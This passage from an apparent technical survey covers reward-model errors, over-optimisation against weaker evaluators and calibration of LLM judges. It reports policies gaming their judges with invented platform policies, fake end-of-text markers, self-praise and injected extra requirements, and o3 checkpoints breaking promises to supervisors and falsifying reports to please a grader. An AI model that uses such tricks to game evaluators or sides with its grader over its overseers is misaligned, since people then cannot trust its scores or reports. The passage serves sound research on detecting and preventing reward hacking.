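The familiar harmful error is scoring a poor response above the best one, which can lead to over-optimisation. But overrating a poor response can also do harm when its score stays below that of the best one. Suppose the common response in the example has a true reward of −1 and the evaluator scores it at 0.8. The evaluator still ranks the excellent response first, so an exponential tilt with a small enough penalty would select the excellent response. Policy gradient instead follows the same path that stalled before. By time 20 the policy writes the overrated response about 97% of the time, and the average true reward has fallen from −0.90 to −0.98.

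This error and the beneficial one affect the same response, and each has a size of 1.8. The evaluator's mean squared error is the same in both cases.

Partial credit can have the same effect in practice. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions added to each prompt, such as a requirement to start with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. If the starting policy followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy in that case learned both instructions in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. If it initially followed the two instructions at similar rates, both rewards tended to work.

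For other pairs of instructions, however, the policy learned both quickly with partial credit, even though their starting success rates were very different. With the all-or-nothing reward, it sometimes learned neither, often because the starting policy almost never satisfied both at once. Starting success rates alone therefore do not determine which reward is better.

### Accurate evaluators that train slowly

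An evaluator can also slow training without making any ranking errors. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish an evaluator's accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, from its reward variance, the variance of its scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the starting reward variance averaged over prompts. Reducing the variance a thousandfold raises this lower bound about tenfold.

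The gradient of a softmax policy shrinks as the reward variance shrinks. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives shrink, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly. Training can therefore be very slow even when an evaluator ranks responses perfectly, for example if it scores three of them at 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. The true reward can rise faster with an evaluator that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but gives one good response a much higher score than the rest.

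The best evaluator also depends on the starting policy. An evaluator that rewards only one good response gives a useful signal to a policy that sometimes produces that response, but almost none to a policy that hardly ever does.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with ranked responses. They used RLOO, a policy gradient method whose baseline, like GRPO's, comes from other responses to the same prompt. The reward model ArmoRM served as the true reward. The researchers trained five evaluators on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between true rewards without changing the ranking. The table shows four of the rewards, all normalised to a common scale.

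| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Evaluator trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate evaluators did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one learned evaluator raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under learned evaluators and sometimes fell.

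After one epoch, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative figure partly reflects the choice of evaluators, which included a perfectly accurate one built to have low variance. The average of variance and accuracy (measured on both sets of responses) had the highest correlation, 0.94. In a further experiment with public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in the reward used for training, but that model was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gain in true reward.

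The variance at the start of training does not explain the stall around mediocre responses. In the five-response example, it is 0.82 under the true reward and only 0.19 under the faulty evaluator, yet training with the faulty evaluator reaches 0.9 far sooner. The variance under the true reward collapses later, once the policy writes the mediocre response almost every time.

### Predicting which evaluator will work

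Shang and colleagues used their classification to design a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. Each test example has a preferred response and one or more worse ones. Ordinary accuracy counts the example as correct if the preferred response gets the highest score. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if every worse response scores below the policy's average score on that prompt, which they estimated from ten samples. This ignores ranking errors among responses that training would suppress anyway.

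The Princeton analysis used RLOO to train four language models of one to three billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts, with 13 reward models as evaluators and ArmoRM as the true reward. For each language model, the published results imply the following rank correlations between an evaluator's accuracy and the increase in true reward.

| Language model | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
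|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The new measure did better on the two Llama models and made little or no difference on the others. With only 13 evaluators, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.29 when there is no real relationship, so these results are weak evidence for the measure. A variant that gave more weight to probable responses did not consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark with different prompts, predicted the results much worse.

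The small reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward had an ordinary accuracy of 83%, near the middle of the group. It produced the largest gain of all 13 evaluators on OLMo, but training the one-billion-parameter Llama model against it lowered the true reward by 1.95. Training that model against any of the other evaluators raised the true reward by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama model's responses to the original's less than 1% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this failure, as it also placed the evaluator in the middle of the group.

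*R-Align* (2026) found a similar divergence with LLM judges. The same eight-billion-parameter policy was trained separately against two judges with comparable benchmark accuracy. Rewards rose steadily with both judges, but the policy kept improving with one and deteriorated sharply with the other.

### Consequences for calibration

If an evaluator is calibrated, its overrating and underrating cancel on average among responses with the same score, but their effects on training need not cancel. Overrating a common poor response can stall training, and underrating a rare excellent one can keep the policy from learning it. The most useful labels for training are therefore on responses that the policy writes often and the evaluator scores above the prompt's average. These responses change as the policy changes.

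Correcting a beneficial error can slow training, but that does not justify underrating mediocre responses on purpose. To do so safely, developers would need to know which responses are mediocre and how updates on them affect better ones. Deliberately lowering scores would also bias the estimate of the policy's value. Developers who try it can use a separate reward for training and keep the calibrated reward for measuring the policy.

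Calibration also affects the reward variance. An exactly calibrated reward is the average true reward at each score, so its variance equals the variance of the true reward minus the average variance of the true reward among responses with the same score. In the earlier three-response example, the true reward has a variance of 0.125 and the calibrated reward 0.096. The less informative the judge's score is about the true reward, the less the calibrated reward varies. This lower variance correctly reflects uncertainty about the true reward, but it also weakens the gradient.

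Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, restores the scale within each prompt. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that under mild conditions this speeds up convergence, though at seven billion parameters they found no statistically distinguishable difference between normalisation schemes. When the gradient is estimated from samples, however, *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the minimum noise in the normalised gradient is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so the prompts whose rewards vary least get the noisiest updates.

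### From the model to real training

The two theories make different simplifying assumptions. The $v^{-1/3}$ bound of Razin and colleagues covers general language models and includes a KL penalty, but their comparisons between evaluators assume a separate logit for each response. Shang and colleagues allow responses to share features but keep those features fixed, whereas a neural network's features change during training. Their theory also leaves out interactions between prompts, although training on other prompts could make an excellent response more common and so end a stall.

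Both theories assume exact gradients, in which every response contributes at every step. In real training, a response with a probability of one in a million will probably never appear in a batch. An evaluator error on such a response then has no direct effect, but an excellent response that rare also gets no direct reinforcement, even if the evaluator scores it correctly. Shang and colleagues repeated their five-response experiment with sampled gradients and again found that the mediocre response slowed training.

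The experiments on language models used a reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward. This made it possible to score every response, but the experiments did not account for ArmoRM's own errors. Shang and colleagues found similar trends when they replaced ArmoRM with another reward model or had a GPT judge compare the trained policies with the originals.

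## Training against one evaluator and scoring with a better one

Before the experiments with ArmoRM, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured over-optimisation using a strong evaluator, the gold evaluator, in place of the true reward. The gold evaluator labels a set of responses, a weaker evaluator learns from those labels, and a policy trains against the weaker evaluator. The gold evaluator then scores the policy at intervals. Because scoring requires few resources, the researcher can track the "true" reward throughout training, which would otherwise take many thousands of human judgements.

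### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters, built for OpenAI's InstructGPT, as their gold evaluator. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher score as the preferred one. They set aside a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each of these, either with PPO or with best-of-$n$ sampling.

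After the runs, they shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and used held-out comparisons to rescale the weaker models' scores. The transport gap, measured against the gold evaluator, was therefore zero at the start. As optimisation continued, the weaker evaluator's average score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score for each method. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves are

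$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it wears off. Their values depend on the method and the evaluator. Setting the derivative to zero shows that best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with a height of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

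In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the evaluator, but $\beta$ fell steadily as the evaluator grew. If $\alpha$ is 1, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so this extended the tested range from a divergence of about 6 to about 10. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it cannot hold near that point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4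 as the gold score. It fitted well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, which is the shape of the best-of-$n$ curve.

For example, one prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten responses, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Of 100 responses, the small model scored an answer about tornadoes highest, much higher than "A sponge", but that answer's gold score was −0.34.

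Gold reward declines only under enough optimization pressure. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found no fall in gold reward for best-of-$n$ up to $n = 256$, a KL divergence of about 4.5. KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because in the 2022 experiments reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ did for the same gain. At equal scores from the weaker evaluator, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

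### Evaluator size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, while training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from that problem. A policy of six billion parameters started with a higher gold score than a smaller one and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the two evaluators was almost the same.

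At a given divergence, policies trained with and without a KL penalty had the same gold score, so the penalty acted like stopping early, as in the earlier example with one shared parameter. The penalty raised the weaker evaluator's score at that divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend on the training settings.

They also asked what kind of error could produce the fall. Suppose the weaker evaluator's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Among responses with a given score, the average gold score then rises in a straight line with slope

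$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, two thirds of any apparent gain is real, and calibration would remove exactly the other third. But such noise cannot make the gold score fall as the evaluator's score rises, so the fall must have another source. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to responses unlike those in the evaluator's training data. For instance, an evaluator that has learned to score longer answers higher will keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

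They did not expect the policies of 2022 to be able to actively manipulate an evaluator, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) repeated the design with LLM judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They wanted to know whether a judge that reasons in writing before scoring provides a better training reward than one that scores immediately.

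The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. Judges from the Qwen3 family were trained on about 164,000 scored responses. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, a step called distillation. They were then trained with GRPO on the reward $1 - (\hat s - s)^2/81$, where $\hat s$ is the judge's score and $s$ is the gold score. This second stage mainly reduced malformed outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%.

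Three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, then trained against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, without a KL penalty. The reward was the judge's expected score, which is the average of the ten possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. At intervals, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

Policies trained against non-reasoning judges repeated the pattern seen in 2022. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of four weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

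With reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters, the gold scores rose throughout training, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. From these curves alone, a reader could conclude that reasoning judges had solved over-optimisation.

### What the policies had learned to write

One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. After 1,100 training steps against the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the Llama policy refused, saying that platform policy forbade it to write text. It added a line marking the end of the response and a bracketed note that the refusal was correct. It then invented the platform policy, with clauses banning essays, word counts and the question it had been asked. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 responses by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

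The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave this top marks. On the essay prompt, its written reasoning treated the invented policy as real and noted that there was no adversarial content, and it gave a 9. Its instructions already included a rule to rate any response crafted to win a high score as very poor. The researchers reworded and restructured the judge's prompt and added rules aimed at this trick, but the trick still worked.

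It also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In this study, GPT-4.1 judged responses on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, by comparing each one with a response from a fixed baseline model. The prompts and format also differed from those used in training. The table gives style-adjusted win rates for two Llama policies and several much stronger models. One of the policies was trained against a judge that scores single responses, the other against a judge that compares pairs.

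| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single-response reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

Without the style adjustment, the pairwise policy won 99.2% of comparisons on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts. It had learned the somewhat different trick of adding fake end-of-text markers and repeated self-praise to its responses, and of restating the user's request with extra requirements that the response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and to mark down the other response for missing them.

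The transfer had limits. Policies that started from the two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark, and the single-response policy fell far behind on hard prompts. Still, an eight-billion-parameter model exploited two much larger judges, only one of which had any connection to its training.

### Agreement with the gold judge did not predict the outcome

Liu and colleagues varied how they built the judges. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

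| Training judge | Agreement | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, distilled from brief reasoning | 79.9 | Fell markedly |
| 8B, distilled from medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but mixed |
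| 4B, distilled from long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled from long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The four-billion-parameter distilled judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet only the policies trained against the smaller judge kept their gold scores. Three judges scored about 86 on a static test, but training against them produced three different results. Static tests use ordinary responses, while training leads the policy to produce responses that these tests don't include.

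Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential, and suggest that supervising the steps of a judgement may matter more than supervising its result. But their finding about the refusals suggests that policies may instead be exploiting errors that the distilled judge shares with the gold judge. A judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b probably also accepts the arguments that gpt-oss-120b accepts, so a policy that learns to exploit the distilled judge also raises its gold score. The other judges had different errors, so exploiting them did not raise the gold score. Distillation alone was not always enough, since policies trained against a distilled judge of 1.7 billion parameters still lost gold score, though less severely than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart.

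### Rubrics checked by a panel

A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria, such as whether a medical answer names a drug's main side effect. The evaluator decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator and the other used gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge of the previous study. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the reference scores.

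On the starting policy's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both domains. To see how much disagreement training added, the researchers measured, every 25 steps, the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Evaluator in training | Medical | Science |
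|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

So by the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, most of what the policy was learning earned undeserved credit. The pattern was the same on the medical prompts when training started from Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The loss also appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak evaluator peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

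More training produced more errors, but the kinds of error hardly changed. In 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the response met only some of several required parts. In 35%, the response left a required statement implicit, and in 29%, the evaluator accepted something that was only related to the requirement. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker evaluator, made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, in nearly the same proportions.

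The training reward didn't show when to stop, because with GPT-4o-mini it kept rising after the panel's score had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues used the policy's own probabilities instead. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric shown, then measured how much less likely those responses were without it. A shrinking difference means that the policy is learning to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. They ran each configuration only once, so the measure's reliability across repeated runs is unknown.

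### When the rubric itself is the fault

So far the panel had used the same rubrics as the training evaluator. Mahmoud and colleagues next had the panel compare the final medical policy, trained with gpt-oss-120b, with the starting policy, both with and without the rubrics. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

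The rubrics make this more likely because about 90% of their weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and under 9% depends on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers note that these are correlations, and nobody has yet retrained the policy with rebalanced rubrics to test whether the imbalance is the cause. But a gold evaluator that applies the same faulty rubric more carefully cannot detect problems the rubric leaves out.

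### Planting a known error

One way around the problem is to create the error on purpose. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a particular format, and self-praise. The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained on only the total. Since the researchers knew both parts, they could tell exactly how much of any gain came from the planted bonus.

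They trained on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine, which gave eight combinations. The policy exploited the bonus in six of them. They dated the start of exploitation to the step when the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had both passed set thresholds. They also calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

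| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both datasets, exploitation began earlier when the feature was more strongly correlated with success. The logit formula predicts this. If good responses tend to have a feature, it becomes more common as they do, as padding did in the three-response example, and the bonus can then act on it directly. With six runs, the relationship is only suggestive. The feature's rarity also matters. Wang and colleagues think the policy failed to find the bonus in the remaining two combinations because it almost never produced the feature.

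The damage showed on benchmarks in the same field. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the starting policy scored 31.7. Training without a planted bonus raised the score to 33.3, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7. The corresponding HealthBench scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. On Arena-Hard, however, where an LLM judge compares responses, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored higher than the policy trained without the bonus, at 10.5 against 8.5.

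### Does training teach a model to side with its grader?

In all these experiments, policies learned tricks specific to their evaluators. A model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what the developers want.

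The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They generated two sets of fictional articles, memos and transcripts, thousands of documents in all, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. The first set described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who prefer explicit loops. The second set reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader over the users.

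The documents had to set the two parties against each other because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it. To test the final method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership. The model trained to please users sided with them against the grader on only one of four sets of tasks, perhaps because its original version already leaned towards the grader.

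They then applied the method to four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether its opponent was the users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. When two of the other parties disagreed with each other, the gap changed little across checkpoints, which makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

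One task tests the model's honesty by having it promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needs to finish the job. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint kept its promise almost always or almost never, depending on which behaviour it had learned the grader would reward. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result. Training a model to cheat had a comparable effect on coding style. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that had learned to exploit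 its tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 2 and 15 points.

This evidence comes from a single large training run, mostly on coding tasks, and these checkpoints had not gone through the safety training that the final o3 received. If the tendency is general, a policy that reasons about its evaluator could exploit an error on prompts where it has never been rewarded for doing so. It could also behave well under a gold evaluator only because it expects to be graded on good behaviour.

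### When the gold evaluator is wrong

Write $g$ for the gold score, $r$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the reward used in training. The residual then has two parts:

$$r - \hat r = (r - g) + (g - \hat r).$$

Experiments with a gold evaluator measure the second part, on the assumption that the first is negligible or at least constant. For the policies that learned to refuse, the second part was small and the first was very large. There were hints of this problem in 2022, when the best of 30,000 responses to the question about what holds water was a definition of a pothole. The gold evaluator scored it 0.55, above "A sponge". Gao and colleagues called the mismatch between gold labels and human intent the main limitation of their work.

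A fall in the gold score is therefore better evidence of exploitation than a rise is of improvement. If the gold score falls while the training score rises, the policy is almost certainly exploiting its evaluator. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found an error that the two evaluators share. Reading a sample of responses, as Liu and colleagues did, is an easy way to tell which happened when the exploit is crude, but a subtle factual error would be harder to spot.

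More evaluators help if their errors differ. Mahmoud and colleagues drew their panel from three companies and found that it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but they do not rule out errors that the panel shares with the evaluators under study. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also tracks a training judge against a stronger one from another model family, says that the stronger judge is not ground truth. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, two gold reward models correlated at 0.925 on reference outputs. This is reassuring for ordinary text, but the models could both be wrong about text that training has pushed towards a weakness they share. Liu and colleagues recommend ensembles of judges and adversarial training to make such weaknesses rarer.

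In a few fields, though not in medical advice or essay writing, a program can replace the gold evaluator. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses rules written as executable code, so the reference score is exact. A four-billion-parameter policy trains against deliberately degraded checkers while the exact one scores every response. One degraded checker, which scored only the final decision, distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones no better than chance. Its reward levelled off within a few steps, leaving the policy almost nothing to learn from.

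The same caution applies to calibration, because developers who label their data with a strong model calibrate to that model's scores, and its errors carry over into every later check. A lower confidence bound computed from gpt-oss-120b's scores on 1,000 of the refusing policy's responses would have been tight and high.

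## Calibrating an LLM judge and auditing each new policy: Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation (CJE), estimates a policy's average true reward from many cheap judge scores and a few labels. It then uses new labels to test whether a calibration fitted on one policy still holds for another. A developer can also run this test on a policy during training. The underlying statistical methods come from medicine, where researchers often must assess a treatment before they can observe the outcome they care about.

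### Surrogate endpoints and the surrogate paradox

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives blood pressure as a well-accepted example. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials have shown that doing so reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. A trial of a new blood pressure drug therefore only has to show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

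A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is not enough to justify this. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a heart-rhythm disorder associated with cardiac death, and won approval. Later trials found that the drug increased the risk of cardiac death. In this surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome, but makes the outcome worse. Over-optimisation can have the same structure, as in the three-response example.

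Cancer researchers therefore also test whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that disease-free survival met this standard as a surrogate for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of colon cancer, while tumour response failed it in most advanced solid tumours. Similarly, a judge should be tested on whether a policy change that raises the average score also raises the average true reward, which correlation across one policy's responses cannot show.

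### The surrogate index

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several short-term measurements into one surrogate for a long-term outcome. Their experimental dataset records who received a treatment and the short-term measurements $S$. Their observational dataset records $S$ and the long-term outcome $Y$, but not the treatment. From the observational data they estimate $\mu(S)$, the average outcome for people with measurements $S$, and call it the surrogate index. They then use the treatment's effect on the index to estimate its effect on the outcome.

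If $w$ is the treatment a person received, the argument takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid w] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, w]\;\big|\; w\big] = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S) \mid w].$$

The second step needs two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy, which Ross Prentice formulated in 1989, means that once $S$ is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome $Y$. Comparability means that $S$ predicts $Y$ in the same way in both datasets. The experiment must also have assigned treatment at random, or as good as at random given what the researchers know about each person.

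Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California. They fitted the index in three locations, then used it with the first six quarters of data from a fourth, Riverside, to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. The estimate was close to the effect measured directly, with a standard error 35% smaller. They could make this comparison because the full nine years of data existed. The method is meant for settings where no dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome, so surrogacy cannot be tested there.

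In CJE, the treatment is the choice of policy, the surrogate is the judge's score and the outcome is the true reward. Surrogacy would require responses with the same score to have the same distribution of true rewards, whichever policy wrote them. CJE requires only that the transport gap is zero under the new policy, which a developer can test with new labels.

### From scores to an estimate

All policies answer the same prompts, and the judge scores every response. The developer then labels a random share of the responses, typically 5% to 25%, and fits the calibration to those labels. The simplest version is the isotonic regression described earlier, which uses only the score. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a two-stage version that also uses response length, because judges often favour long responses regardless of quality. This version first fits a smooth curve that predicts the label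 from score and length, then ranks the responses by this prediction and runs isotonic regression on the ranks. Two responses with the same score but different lengths can therefore receive different calibrated rewards.

Averaging the calibrated rewards of all $n$ responses gives a first estimate. CJE corrects it with the residuals of the $m$ labelled responses:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat r(S_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in L}\big(r_i - \hat r^{(-i)}(S_i)\big).$$

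Here $L$ is the labelled set and $r_i$ is the label for response $i$. The data are divided into several groups, called folds, and $\hat r^{(-i)}$ is a calibration fitted without the fold that contains response $i$. That fold must be left out because isotonic residuals average exactly zero on the data used for fitting, so they would correct nothing. If the calibrated rewards average 0.74 and the held-out residuals average −0.02, the corrected estimate is 0.72.

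The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap, which draws prompts at random with replacement, refits the calibration on the labels in that draw, and recomputes the estimate. This is repeated 2,000 times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the results. Refitting matters because the calibration is often the largest source of uncertainty. In the main benchmark, the calibration accounted for about 90% of the variance with 1,000 responses and 50 labels. Intervals that treated the calibration as fixed contained the true value only 15–52% of the time. Adding a separate estimate of the calibration's variance raised this to 70–89%, and the bootstrap with the residual correction reached 93–99%.

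The same variance figures show how to divide a budget. If scores cost $c_S$ each and labels $c_Y$, and the variance is $\sigma_S^2/n + \sigma_Y^2/m$, the best ratio of labels to scores is

$$\frac{m}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{c_S}{c_Y}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_S}.$$

In the benchmark, labels cost about 16 times as much as scores, and this formula gives a label share of about 17%.

### The transport audit

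If the labels all come from the starting policy, the residual correction cannot detect a transport gap in another policy. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend labelling another 50 to 200 random responses from each new policy and running a t-test of whether their average residual is zero. The developer reuses the calibration if the policy passes, and otherwise either recalibrates with labels from that policy or does not report an absolute value for it. Adding the measured gap to the estimate would also correct the average, but they prefer recalibration.

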